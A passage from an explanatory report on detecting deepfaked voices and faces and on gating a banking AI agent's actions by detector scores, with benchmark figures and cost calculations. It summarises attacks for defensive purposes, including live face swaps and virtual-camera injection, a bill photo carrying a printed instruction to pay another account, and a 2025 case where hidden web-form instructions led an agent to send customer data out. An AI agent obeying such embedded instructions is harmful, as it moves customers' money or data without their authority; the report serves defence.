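Flicker remains detectable after moderate processing. Giving real and fake videos the same resolution, frame rate and encoding left CHROM's AUC at 0.986 or higher, though heavy compression cut it to 0.857. The AUC was lower still, at 0.604, on an older set of face swaps whose makers had deliberately reduced flicker. A CHROM detector trained on one collection also flagged 99.1% of the real videos in another, so it had largely learned where a video came from. That result is more worrying for a bank, because a customer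 with an unfamiliar phone might be wrongly flagged too.

So far, video detectors have not had much of an advantage over detectors that examine single frames, although motion ought to give them one. *FakeI2V-Bench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two types on 97,548 videos. The best video detector had a mean AUC of 0.800 and the best image detector 0.802. After the researchers trained the image detectors further on video frames and combined the frame scores in several ways, the best one reached 0.938.

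### Passive and active liveness detection

Liveness detection must also catch impostors who use no AI and instead show the camera a printed photo, a screen or a mask. Passive methods judge an ordinary image or short video without asking the user to do anything. A printed photo may show paper texture and printer dots. A screen's pixel grid can interfere with the camera's and produce wavy patterns. Masks reflect light differently from skin and tend to move stiffly. In video, the software can also look for blinking, small facial movements and depth. Many of these signs are fine details, so a cheap camera or heavy compression hides them much as it hides generator traces.

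Active methods give the user a task or change the scene. If the user turns their head, the nose moves further across the picture than the ears, whereas the parts of a flat photo all move together. Some systems flash colours on the phone's screen and check that the face reflects each colour at the right moment and that the light falls across it as it would on a curved surface. With four colours and six flashes there are 4⁶, or 4,096, possible sequences, so a video recorded earlier is very unlikely to show the right one. However, strong daylight can make the reflection too faint to detect, and some users cannot easily turn their heads.

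Random tasks, such as turning the head, are less useful against a live face swap because the thief can perform them while the software draws the customer's face over their own. Coloured light is harder to handle because the software has to reproduce the changing reflections on the fake face without a noticeable delay.

To detect fakes, a fingerprint sensor may test the skin's electrical properties, sweat spreading from the pores, how the ridges stretch under pressure, or light scattered from beneath the surface. A silicone copy may reproduce the ridges perfectly and still fail these tests. Iris scanners usually photograph the eye in near-infrared light. They look for the dots of a printed eye, the pattern of a textured contact lens, reflections from the cornea, and a pupil that shrinks in brighter light.

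### One face check, step by step

Suppose the caller opens the bank's link in a phone browser. A typical check might go like this:

1. The bank's server opens a session with a one-time code and picks a random task, such as "turn left, then look up".
2. The web page asks for access to the camera and may test how the camera responds to changes in its settings.
3. The customer performs the task, and the browser sends the video to the server.
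4. Software finds the face, crops and straightens it, and asks for another attempt if the picture is too dark or blurred.
5. A liveness detector scores the video, and a deepfake detector may score it too.
6. A face recognition network turns the face into an embedding and compares it with the one the bank stored at enrolment, much as speaker verification does with voices.
7. The server passes the results to the gate.

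Liveness detection usually runs before face matching, so that the system compares only genuine samples with its database, according to *Virtual camera detection* (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues, 2025). A thief who holds up a photo of the customer should fail the liveness check (step 5). A thief who shows their own face should pass that check but fail face matching (step 6). A thief with a good live face swap can perform the liveness task and will probably match the customer's face. If the deepfake detector misses the swap, the only remaining defence is the camera test in step 2.

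### Checking the camera, the device and the data path

Liveness detection relies on the video showing what was in front of the sensor, which is not the case when an attacker injects biometric data. Even an old, real video of the customer would show living skin and natural blinking, so the evidence of the attack is in how the data arrived. CEN therefore separates defences against the injection method from defences against the false sample, and describes ways to combine them.

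Detectors can identify some virtual cameras by name, because programs such as OBS Studio create them under recognisable names. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues at Verigram, a company that runs face checks, collected 2,812 attack sessions made with virtual cameras, but in 2,078 of them the name was missing or disguised, often as something like "front" or "back".

One system tests for virtual cameras by requesting unusual picture heights, such as 11 or 1,001 pixels, and frame rates from 1 to 200 a second. It records what the browser reports, what the camera delivers and how long each change takes. A physical camera often needs time to reconfigure its hardware, while a virtual one only changes numbers in software. In one pair of sessions on the same type of computer and browser, the physical camera took at least 57 times as long as the OBS virtual camera for four of the six requests. OBS also stayed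 at 640 by 360 pixels when the page asked for more, while the physical camera went up to 1,920 by 1,080.

No single response is enough to identify an attack, because phones, browsers and cameras vary so much. Verigram's researchers therefore trained a classifier on all the responses, using 32,812 sessions. Its AUC was above 0.9, but it rejected many genuine users when set to catch nearly all attacks. With 10% of attacks missed, it rejected 14.6% of genuine users. That figure rose to 68.3% with 1% missed and 91.7% with 0.1% missed. The researchers say that a larger training set gave noticeably better results, and they recommend the test as one layer among several. At the 10% setting, it could still prompt an extra check.

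The test also covers only virtual cameras. An attacker might instead replace the video after the browser has captured it, or alter the browser's responses to the test. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* lists replayed data, device emulators and manipulation of programming interfaces among the forms of injection. An emulator imitates a whole phone in software, so the attacker controls everything it reports about the device.

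Banks need ordinary computer security against these routes. A banking app can use the phone's security hardware to confirm that the app is unmodified and running on a real phone. Encryption protects the video between the app and the server, and the one-time code stops a thief from reusing a recording in a later session. A web page can verify much less about the device than an app can, and even an app's checks may fail if the thief controls the phone's operating system. ISO brought together its information security and biometrics committees to write an injection standard because the problem involves both fields, according to Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way*.

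### Checking whether the sound fits the picture

A thief could combine a real video of the customer with a real recording of the same customer saying something else. Because both are genuine, a detector can catch the forgery only by comparing the audio with the video. For example, speakers have to close their lips to make a "b" or "p", so an open mouth during either sound is suspicious.

Zong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech-Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization*, built a detector for this situation. It takes two seconds of video at 25 frames a second, crops each frame to the mouth, and converts the mouth movements and the sound into two sequences of vectors with matching time steps. At each step it combines the sound vector a and the mouth vector v into

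c = [a, v, a × v, |a − v|]

where the multiplication and subtraction work number by number. The product is large where both vectors have large values, and the last term is large where they differ. A final network pools these combinations over the clip and returns a score.

The detector caught 95.9% of the fakes that paired a real video with other speech by the same person, and wrongly flagged 3 of 320 real videos. It caught 95.6% when the speech came from somebody else, so changing the speaker made almost no difference. Comparing the lips and the sound closely in time mattered much more, since a version that summarised each separately before comparing them caught only about 6% of these spliced fakes.

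A stronger attacker also redraws the mouth to match the new words. Zong and colleagues' detector caught 93% to 95% of such fakes made with Wav2Lip, which was in its training data, but 82.8% of those made with Video-Retalking, which was not. *Ariadne's Thread of LipSync* (2026) observes that newer generators increasingly remove the timing errors on which earlier detectors relied, and proposes comparing lip movement with head movement instead. Lip-sync detectors are also specialised, because face swaps leave different traces. *LADDER* (2026) cites one lip-sync detector whose AUC on face swaps was only 0.50 to 0.72.

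This kind of evidence can remain usable after compression. *LoCC* (2026), which compares each mouth frame with a reconstruction by a model trained on real mouths, reports good results at several compression levels. Low frame rates may do more harm than compression, because lips can close for a "b" in less than a tenth of a second, and a video call that drops to ten frames a second may miss the closure. Shrinking the picture can also leave too few pixels around the mouth.

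Similar checks can compare a voice with the apparent age of a face, or an echo with the size of the room. These checks are looser, since many voices could plausibly belong to one face, but an attacker who forges one channel must still make it consistent with the others. Sound can also reveal that a convincing video is fake. *VideoASMR-Bench* (2025) gives examples of generated clips that an AI model judged to be real without sound, but judged to be generated when it was also given the soundtrack.

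That advantage shrinks when one model produces all the channels. *Omni-Judge* (2026) describes Sora 2 and Veo 3, video generators from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as a departure from earlier systems, which typically made silent clips or needed a separate program for the sound. A model trained on matching sound and pictures learns to produce them, so its output can pass a consistency check. *VABench* (2025) found that joint generators tend to do better than separate video and audio models used in sequence.

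Generated sound and video still did not match perfectly in the first half of 2026. In *BRITE* (2026), which asked video generators for implausible scenes, synchronisation was the weakest point overall. Sora 2 scored 0.55 for it, against 0.94 for showing the right subject. *Beyond Time Shifts* (2026) ranked Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 highest for matching sounds to physical events, and found that LTX-2, whose weights anyone can download, did worse. These benchmarks grade generators and do not test detectors, so they indicate only indirectly how much evidence remains for a detector to find.

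A live impostor may not need a joint generator to match lips to speech. If the impostor speaks into a voice-cloning program while another program swaps the face, the fake voice and face both follow the same real mouth movements. The fake lips close for every "b" because the impostor's do, and the impostor only has to keep the two programs' delays equal.

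## From a detector's score to an agent's action

Whether the bank should send the £4,000 depends on the score for the caller's voice, here 0.73, and also on how rare fake callers are and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. This section covers theory and design. The calculations show what assumed error rates imply, and most of the gates are proposals that researchers have tested only on text or not at all, rather than behind a voice or face filter.

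### How often a flag is right

Suppose 17 of 10,000 calls to the bank's agent are fake, a rate in line with figures from deployed systems. The filter flags 95% of the fakes and 1% of the genuine calls. It therefore catches about 16 fakes and wrongly flags about 100 genuine calls, so only about one in seven flagged calls is fake.

The general formula counts the same two groups. If b is the base rate (the share of all inputs that are manipulated), T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, then flagged fakes make up bT of all calls and flagged genuine calls make up (1 − b)F. The chance that a flagged call is fake is therefore

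P(fake | flag) = bT / (bT + (1 − b)F)

With b = 0.0017, T = 0.95 and F = 0.01, this gives 13.9%. Catching all 17 fakes (T = 1) would raise the figure only to 15%, whereas cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 62%.

Computer security researchers met this problem long before deepfakes. Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that a network intrusion detector needs a very low false alarm rate to be useful, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) says the field still has no clear idea of how low. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) makes the same point about searching large collections of video, where fewer than one in a million may be a deepfake. If one in a million were fake, the bank's filter would be right about once in 10,500 flags.

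Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, calculate how the share of justified interventions changes with the base rate of attacks. Their hypothetical defence stops 90% of attacks and leaves 99% of legitimate interactions undisturbed. If 1% of interactions are attacks, 47.6% of its interventions are justified. That share falls to 8.3% if 0.1% are attacks and to 0.9% if 0.01% are. The AUC would be the same in all three cases, so a bank cannot judge how useful a flag is from a benchmark score.

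Base rates also differ between requests, because thieves call about payments rather than routine matters such as opening hours. Ho and colleagues suggest limiting some checks to high-value decisions, which raises the effective base rate. Suppose all 17 fake callers are among 500 people who want to pay someone new. If the filter runs only on those 500 calls, it still catches 16 fakes but wrongly flags only about 5 customers, so 77% of its flags are right. A low score is less reassuring, however, because 0.18% of callers who pass are fake, compared with 0.009% when the filter runs on all 10,000 calls.

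### When a second check is worth its cost

A bank does not have to choose between paying and refusing. It can ask for a step-up check, such as a confirmation in the customer's app. Let p be the chance that the caller is fake, L the loss if a fake succeeds, and c the cost of asking a genuine customer, including the customer's time and the chance that they give up. If the bank doesn't ask, its expected loss is pL. If it asks, and the check always stops a fake, it bears only the cost of bothering genuine customers, (1 − p)c. Asking is cheaper when pL > (1 − p)c, which rearranges to

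p > c / (L + c)

With c = $5 and L = $50,000, the limit is 0.01%. Before scoring, a caller has a 0.17% chance of being fake, so without a filter the bank should check every caller. If a caller passes the filter described above, that chance falls to about 0.009%, just under the limit, so the bank can skip the check.

A weaker filter leads to a different decision. Assume it makes 25% errors in both directions, which is realistic for unfamiliar fakes. A pass leaves a chance of about 0.06%, six times the limit. A flag raises it to 0.5%. The bank should ask in either case, so the filter changes nothing. If the bank trusts its passes anyway, it loses a lot of money:

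| Policy for 10,000 calls | Genuine callers asked | Fakes that succeed | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 17 | $850,000 |
| Ask everyone | 9,983 | 0 | $50,000 |
| Ask only callers flagged by the stronger filter | 100 | 0.85 | $43,000 |
| Ask only callers flagged by the weaker filter | 2,496 | 4.25 | $225,000 |

Even the stronger filter saves only about $7,000, or 70 cents a call, compared with asking everyone. The saving also depends on knowing the filter's miss rate to within a percentage point, and no bank knows that for next month's voice cloners. If the filter missed 6% of fakes instead of 5%, or if 20 calls in 10,000 were fake instead of 17, the chance that a passing call was fake would be slightly above 0.01%, and the bank should go back to asking everyone.

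Filters are more useful for medium-sized sums. With the same $5 cost and base rate, the stronger filter changes the decision for any loss between about $31 and $58,000. Below that range the bank should not ask even after a flag, and above it the bank should ask even after a pass. For the weaker filter, the range is roughly $980 to $8,800. The £4,000 payment falls within both ranges, so at the average base rate even a poor filter could spare some customers a check. But if thieves concentrate on new payees, as in the example of 500 calls, a pass from the stronger filter still leaves a 0.18% chance of fraud. That is above the 0.1% limit for a loss of about $5,000, so the bank should ask.

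The formula assumes that the check stops every fake, but a thief who has also taken over the customer's phone will receive the confirmation. If a check stops only a share s of fakes, the limit rises to c/(sL + c). For a check that works half the time, the limit roughly doubles when c is small compared with L. The check is then worth requesting in fewer cases, and other controls have to prevent more of the loss.

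### Combining scores

Odds make it easier to combine several pieces of evidence. The odds of a fake are the chance of a fake divided by the chance of a genuine call, here 17 to 9,983, or 1 to 587. A result's likelihood ratio is how many times more often it occurs with fakes than with genuine calls. A flag from the stronger filter has a likelihood ratio of 95% divided by 1%, or 95. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 95 to 587, the same 14% chance of a fake as before. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 5% divided by 99%, or about 0.05.

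If a second detector is equally good and makes its errors independently, its flag multiplies the odds by another 95, and two flags give a 94% chance that the call is fake. If both detectors make exactly the same errors, the second flag adds no information and the chance stays at 14%. Even partial overlap weakens the evidence. If the second detector still catches 95% of the fakes but repeats one in ten of the first detector's false alarms, two flags give only a 61% chance.

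Speech detectors are likely to make the same errors. Many use features from XLS-R or similar models, and all three that Staněk and colleagues compared gave high fake scores to heavily compressed real speech. A customer on a poor line could therefore set off every detector the bank owns. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, warn that signals that look independent may fail together, for instance after someone passes an image through another generator. They recommend showing such dependencies and disagreements instead of hiding them in one score. A bank can run its detectors on the same genuine calls to measure how often they wrongly flag the same ones.

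Raw scores are not likelihood ratios, even when they run from 0 to 1. The training set of ASVspoof 5 contains 163,560 fake clips and 18,797 real ones, so the odds of a fake are almost 9 to 1. If a detector learns from that mixture without correction, a score of 0.73 means odds of 2.7 to 1, which are lower than the odds in the training set. The score is then evidence that the caller is genuine, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.3. Developers often correct for the imbalance during training, but a bank would still be wrong to read 0.73 as a 73% chance of fraud, because fakes are much rarer on its phone line.

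The remedy is to calibrate the scores, adjusting them on labelled recordings until they work as likelihood ratios. *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (Kurnaz, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) did this by multiplying each score by one learned number and adding another. On a measure of how badly scores perform as likelihood ratios, the synthetic-speech detector improved from 7.08 to 0.37. The speaker verification scores needed little calibration.

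### Scoring the speaker and the fake together

Averaging a speaker verification score with a synthetic-speech score can let a clone in. Kurnaz and colleagues treat the decision as a choice between three possibilities: the caller is the real customer, another real person, or a fake. The system should accept the caller if

C₁ × P(customer) > C₂ × P(other person) + C₃ × P(fake)

where C₁ is the cost of rejecting the customer, C₂ the cost of accepting another person and C₃ the cost of accepting a fake. In their experiments, the costs were 1, 10 and 20. If the bank can rule out another real person, the condition reduces to the rule for step-up checks, and the system should reject any caller whose chance of being fake exceeds 1/(20 + 1), or 4.8%.

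To apply the idea to scores, let A be how many times likelier the sound is if it comes from the customer than from another person, and B how many times likelier it is from the customer than from a fake. Let ρ be the share of fakes among all impostors. With the costs of the errors set equal, the joint score is

s = −log[(1 − ρ)/A + ρ/B]

These invented figures, with ρ = 0.5, compare it with simply adding the logarithms:

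| Caller | A | B | log A + log B | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer, with a cold | 3 | 6 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| A clone of the customer | 1,000 | 0.02 | 3.0 | −3.2 |

The clone scores higher on the simple sum because its close match to the customer's voice outweighs the evidence that it is synthetic. In the joint score, a tiny B makes ρ/B huge, and no degree of similarity can compensate. A simpler method rejects the caller if either detector does. That also stops the clone, but it ignores how strong each result is, so a customer who narrowly fails one test is rejected however well they do on the other.

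The joint score is better in theory, and it has also done better in tests. When Kurnaz and colleagues combined separately trained detectors, switching from the linear to the joint formula cut the expected cost of errors on ASVspoof 5 development data from 0.721 to 0.366. They also trained the two parts together, which reduced the cost on the evaluation data from 0.251 to 0.196. This made the system better at rejecting fakes, for which the EER fell from 11.9% to 7.6%, but worse at telling the customer from other people, for which the EER rose from 4.2% to 8.0%.

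That trade-off reflects the chosen costs and an assumption that 5% of attempts are fakes, about 30 times the rate in the bank example. A bank would have to set its own values for both. It should also keep the two component scores after combining them, because "synthetic voice" and "wrong person" call for different responses. A customer who speaks through a synthesiser because of illness needs another way to confirm the payment, whereas a stranger should be refused.

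### False alarms over a long task

An agent that books a trip or sorts a folder of receipts may take in dozens of images and recordings. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of genuine inputs and the errors are independent, the chance of getting through n inputs without a false alarm is 0.99ⁿ. For 30 inputs this is 74%, so false alarms interrupt about 26% of tasks of that size.

As with overlapping windows of speech, the real rate depends on how often errors coincide, and can differ considerably from 26% when measured on agents. If the filter flagged every input from the 1% of users with a bad microphone and none from anyone else, it would interrupt only 1% of tasks, but that would include every task those users started.

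Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, propose that security controls wrongly block less than 5% of the work in a representative set of tasks. If each task has 30 independent inputs and any flag stops the task, a filter meets that target only if its false positive rate is below about 0.17% per input. Many detectors miss a large share of fakes at such a strict setting.

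An alternative is to score fewer inputs. If only 3 of the 30 inputs bear on a payment, and the gate ignores flags on the rest, false alarms interrupt about 3% of tasks. But this requires tracing which inputs influenced the payment, since an instruction hidden in the fourth image might affect what the agent does after the thirtieth.

The chance of a miss also grows with repeated attempts. A thief with a 5% chance of getting past the filter on each independent attempt has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts. Fourteen calls about one account would look suspicious, but calls spread across 14 customers' accounts might not. The gate therefore needs to count attempts across the whole bank as well as score each call.

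### What the gate can do with a score

The crudest gate is a hard block, which refuses any request with a high score. It is quick and needs no response from the customer or staff. But in the example of 10,000 calls, it would turn away about six genuine customers for every thief. A hard block makes most sense where a refusal does little harm, such as when the customer can easily use the app instead.

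Graded permissions depend on the action as well as the score. An article from the publisher O'Reilly advises companies to sort an agent's actions by the worst that could happen if one went ahead wrongly. In its example, a purchasing agent may approve invoices from registered suppliers up to $50,000, but a person must review anything above $10,000. When the agent proposes to pay $1.2 million, ordinary code rejects the request before it reaches the payment system. Adding the score from a signal filter to such rules might give a bank a policy like this invented one:

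| Request by phone | Low score | High score | No score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| £40 to a known payee | Pay | Confirm in the app | Confirm in the app |
| £4,000 to a new payee | Confirm in the app | Confirm in the app, then staff review | Confirm in the app, then staff review |
| Change the phone used for confirmations | Confirm on the old phone | Refuse and offer a branch visit | Refuse and offer a branch visit |

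The last action moves no money, but it deserves the strictest treatment because a thief who controls the confirmation phone can approve every later payment.

Rules like these work only if the agent proposes each action in a fixed form, with separate fields for the payee and the amount. If it writes "please pay the builder", another language model has to interpret the sentence, and an attacker may be able to deceive that model too. O'Reilly accepts that a model must sometimes extract an amount from speech or an email, but says the gate should check the result against the bank's records.

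A step-up check should use evidence that the attacker has not already forged. Asking a caller to repeat a phrase adds little if the voice may be cloned, because the attacker can usually generate the new phrase too. A confirmation in the app tests control of a device, and it can show the payee and amount so the customer knows what they are approving. Shared knowledge can also work. Ho and colleagues describe how someone at Ferrari stopped a person impersonating a senior executive by asking a question only the real executive could answer.

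The confirmation should then authorise only that payment. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes software that runs a high-risk command only if it comes with a signed, single-use token that is limited in scope and expires. The software checks the token outside the language model, so text generated by the model cannot replace a missing token. In one test, the software rejected all 452 attempts to reuse a token immediately after its first use.

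Human review suits rare cases in which a mistake would do serious harm. The stronger filter would send reviewers about 116 calls in every 10,000, 100 of them genuine, and people who dismiss about six false alarms for each real one may start dismissing them all. Looking harder at the sample doesn't help much. Jia and colleagues cite research in which people performed close to chance at telling generated faces from real ones. A reviewer adds more by calling the customer back on a known number or checking the account's history.

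Reviewers might also benefit from knowing why a clip got its score. *From Scores to Evidence* (2026) keeps several component scores alongside the final one, including how closely a clip resembles known real and fake recordings. On 4,080 clips from ASVspoof 5, the combined score had an equal error rate of 8.43%, worse than the 6.71% of a WavLM detector alone. The paper presents this record of scores as a tool for examining errors afterwards and does not test whether it helps anyone make better decisions during a call.

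### When no answer arrives

A gate needs a rule for what to do when a check returns no result. The filter may crash or get too little speech to score, the customer may ignore the message, or no reviewer may be free. Kurnaz and colleagues note that a verification system can have a third output, "no decision", for audio that is too short or noisy. If the gate treats a missing score as a low one, a thief can get through by adding noise or saying very little.

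The usual security advice is to fail closed, which means refusing an action unless every required check succeeds. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) describes a gate that allows an action only if it is within the agent's scope, the user is authorized to order it, the amount is acceptable and it does not duplicate an earlier order. However, failing closed also lets an attacker who can overload the filter stop everybody's payments. For the £4,000, the bank could hold the payment for an hour and cancel it if nobody confirms, but it doesn't need such caution for a question about opening hours.

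A correct flag must also arrive in time to be useful. Ho and colleagues define a decision margin as the time at which the harmful action can go ahead minus the time at which the defence intervenes. If the filter needs 3.5 seconds of speech and the agent can pay after 3 seconds, the margin is −0.5 seconds and the warning comes too late. Software can make an agent's payment wait for the score, but a bank cannot hold back an employee in the same way when a deepfake of their boss is pressuring them.

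### Why a pass must not grant authority

A caller who passes the detector's check may still not be authorized to move the money. In *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions*, a survey of agents that process sound, Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026) add the question of whether the speaker was addressing the agent. A smart speaker should not place an order because of what a visitor says while chatting in the kitchen, even though the visitor's voice is genuine.

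*MSI-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants in conversations with several people, includes cases where one person asks for an action that someone else controls. The assistant should act if the person in charge has approved that exact action, refuse if they have rejected it, and check with them if they are undecided. All the voices could be genuine in each case, so a signal filter would not help the assistant choose.

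One safe design uses a detector's score only to remove permissions, never to add them. The account rules first determine what the customer may do, and a high score then shortens that list or adds a check. The agent can still skip a confirmation after a pass, as long as the account rules already allow that payment without one. This limits the damage when the detector misses a fake, because the thief gets only the customer's ordinary permissions, though these may still include sending £4,000.

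An agent should not treat everything inside a genuine input as authorised. For example, a customer may ask an agent to pay a bill and send an unedited photo of it, on which the issuer has printed an instruction to pay a second account. *PIPES* (2026), a defence against prompt injection, applies the rule that content does not gain authority by appearing inside an authorised response. Under this rule, the agent should treat the customer's request as an order and the printed text only as information about the bill.

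The results of checks can also be lost before they reach the gate. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) studied language models that approve or refuse actions based on notes from other parts of an agent. When a note lost its warning that an authorisation was unverified, one small model's approval of risky actions rose from 5% to 60% (Llama-3.1-8B). Ordinary summarising was enough to remove such warnings. Hu therefore recommends storing the verification status as structured data attached to the claim. A filter's score needs to be stored the same way, because a summary could otherwise drop it before it reaches the gate.

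### Should the filter decide?

A bank might have good reasons to rely on the filter alone for calls on an ordinary phone line. A thief with a cloned voice asks for something the customer is entitled to do, so a rule about amounts and payees may not block the request, and the audio signal is one of the few things that distinguishes the thief from the customer. The filter also runs without interrupting callers, while asking every caller to confirm every request would defeat much of the purpose of a voice agent. Where losses are small or reversible, the calculation above supports acting on the score alone.

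Some stricter defences depend on this problem already being solved. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway on a separate computer that checks a cryptographic signature on each message before an agent's command can run. In the paper's tests of 15 language models on eight attacks, the share of attacks each model refused ranged from 38% to 100%, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to the model. Attackers can still deceive a model, but the gateway prevents a deceived model from exceeding the verified user's authority. An ordinary phone call carries no such signature from the customer, and a thief using a cloned voice is trying to act with the customer's authority.

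One argument against relying on the filter is that the attacker controls the input. Bhattarai and Vu, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, argue that no system can reliably separate commands from data by examining content, because an attacker can shape the content to cross whatever boundary the system has learned. They are writing about language models, but the argument also applies to signal filters, which classify input made by an attacker too. They propose a gate in which the model chooses from a fixed list of actions, an ordinary program checks the choice against written rules, and separate software carries it out. Persuasive text cannot change the result of the check, because the program does not interpret text.

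They also argue that a 5% success rate for attacks is not reassuring, since a single success can expose credentials. A bank could still put a price on a 5% miss rate, as insurers do with burglary, but only if each loss has a ceiling and the misses are spread out. If a new voice cloner consistently defeats the filter, thieves will use it on as many customers as they can, and the average miss rate from last year's tests will be a poor guide to the losses.

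Several proposals would track where each input came from and use the filter as one signal among several. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, a survey of attacks on robots, want each piece of information to carry its source, age, evidence of integrity and a list of the actions it may influence. A sign on a wall could then help a robot understand a room but could not override its user. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026) gives each source a level of authority, finds the instruction that drove the agent's decision, and checks whether that instruction's source has the minimum level the decision requires. In such a system, a high score from a signal filter could lower a recording's level of authority. Wang and colleagues found that controls on agents' actions rarely use information about the sound or the speaker, so this connection mostly remains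 to be built.

Fixed rules can also fail. O'Reilly describes a 2025 attack on Agentforce, a Salesforce product for building agents, in which researchers hid instructions in a web form and got an agent to send customer data to an outside address. The address used a domain on Salesforce's trusted list, but the domain's registration had expired and the researchers had bought it for about five dollars. A gate that checked the list would have approved the transfer. Bhattarai and Vu concede that good rules are hard to write and that their design does not prevent harm through permitted actions.

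Checking only the final action can also miss earlier damage, such as false information an attacker planted days before, and can cause too many unnecessary stops. Liu and colleagues found that 46 of the 61 defences in their survey cover the interface through which a robot acts, but only two cover its context and memory.

For the £4,000 payment, these positions differ less than they seem to. One of Bhattarai and Vu's example rules blocks an agent that has just read something untrusted from accessing confidential data until the user confirms. A bank could likewise treat every voice on an ordinary phone line as untrusted and require confirmation in the app before any payment to a new payee. The thief's clone would then fail even if the filter missed it, unless the thief also had the customer's phone. The filter would still be useful on smaller payments, where a low score could spare the customer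 a confirmation, and on large ones, where a high score could send a confirmed payment to a member of staff.

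## Benchmark tests on unfamiliar fakes

A bank that skips a confirmation because of a low score is relying on the filter's miss rate, which usually comes from a benchmark, a fixed collection of labelled recordings or pictures. The filter's developers may have trained it on fakes from the same tools that made the benchmark, whereas a thief can use a tool released last week. The experiments in this section measure how much worse detectors do on kinds of fakes they were not trained on. They all test detectors on files, and none tests a filter in front of an agent that acts.

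### Cloned voices against a voice check and a filter

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, tested both checks a bank might run on a caller. They trained three free voice-cloning systems on 20 minutes of real speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers, half of them women. GPT-SoVITS and Bert-VITS2 read text aloud in the cloned voice, while RVC converts one person's speech into another's voice. Each system then produced 20 minutes of fake speech per speaker.

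The researchers set their speaker verification system to accept only 1 in 10,000 ordinary impostors. It accepted 43.1% of the clones from RVC, 56.2% of those from GPT-SoVITS and 82.7% of those from Bert-VITS2, which is at least 4,000 times the rate for ordinary impostors. The researchers trained this system themselves on a public dataset, although the paper's abstract calls the verifiers commercial, so the result is not a measurement of any particular bank's product. A thief with less than 20 minutes of the victim's speech might also succeed less often.

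Hong and colleagues then trained a filter, XLS-R with AASIST, on real and cloned speech from 30 of the speakers. When tested on other speakers, with clones from the same three systems, its equal error rate (EER) was 0.83%. On speech from eight newer systems, most of them closed-source or available only as demonstrations, the EER rose to 24.84%.

That second test set had only 157 real clips and 169 fakes. An EER of 24.84% means the filter misclassified about 39 real clips and 42 fakes. With so few clips, either error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 32%, though even 18% is far above 0.83%. About 20 clips per system are also too few to show which of the eight systems caused the high error rate.

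Unfamiliarity alone does not seem to cause this many errors. The same filter had EERs of only 3.48% and 4.59% on two English test sets from ASVspoof 2021, although its training data contained neither English nor the synthesisers that made those fakes. Those synthesisers are several years old. Hong and colleagues found that many of the errors on the eight newer systems involved speech from diffusion models, which produce more natural rhythm and breathing.

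Noise caused almost as much damage but was much easier to fix. When background noise was a tenth as powerful as the speech, the EER rose from 0.83% to 16.24%. After the researchers added simulated noise to the training clips, the EER was 2.55% on noisy speech and 0.53% on speech without added noise. Developers can simulate background noise in advance, but not the output of an unreleased synthesiser.

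If an unfamiliar cloner fooled the bank's speaker verification as often as Bert-VITS2 did, and the verification and the filter made their errors independently, about one clone in five would pass both checks. The filter, at that setting, would also flag a quarter of the real customers.

### ASVspoof 5: keeping the test fakes out of the training data

ASVspoof 5 is the largest public test of this kind for speech. Earlier editions used about 100 speakers recorded in studio conditions, while this one uses audiobook recordings of almost 2,000 people, each made with the reader's own equipment. The organisers also crowdsourced the fakes, and contributors tested them against stand-ins for the detectors that competitors were likely to build, according to *ASVspoof 5*, an early overview by Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024).

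*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026), the organisers' later evaluation, describes how they kept the test unfamiliar. The training data contains eight attacks, each a different way of making fakes. The development data, on which teams tune their systems, contains eight others, and the evaluation data another 16. No speaker appears in more than one part. Seven of the 16 evaluation attacks are adversarial, meaning that someone altered the fakes to fool a detector, a speaker verification system or both. The organisers also passed some of the evaluation recordings, real and fake, through codecs or a simulated phone connection, but did not do this to the training data.

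Fifty-three teams took part. In the closed condition they could train only on the supplied data, while in the open condition they could also use outside data and pretrained speech models. Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* that the best open entry had an EER of 2.59%, against 29.12% for the organisers' AASIST baseline.

The organisers ranked the teams by detection cost instead of the EER. This measure counts rejecting a real speaker about twice as heavily as accepting a fake. A perfect system scores 0 and one that accepts everything scores 1. In the closed condition, adversarial alteration substantially raised the typical score for one synthesiser's fakes. In a separate contest that combined detection with speaker verification, a different alteration raised a similar score by more than 0.1. Pretrained models greatly narrowed the gap between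 adversarial and ordinary fakes but did not close it.

Encodec, a neural-network codec, worsened detection more than the older, conventional codecs did. Among the better half of the open entries, the median cost was 0.26 on recordings passed through Encodec and below 0.2 on those passed through conventional codecs.

How hard a fake is to detect depends on what the detector was trained on as well as on how good the fake sounds. In the closed condition, teams did worst on MaryTTS, an old system that joins fragments of recorded speech, and best on two recent voice cloners. With pretrained models, MaryTTS was among the easiest to detect and YourTTS, a free voice cloner, was the hardest.

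After the challenge, four of the top five open teams agreed to run their systems on other collections. The organisers gave them 3,000 real and 3,000 fake clips from each collection.

| Test set | EERs of the four systems |
|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3% to 4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4% to 12.3% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3% to 26.6% |
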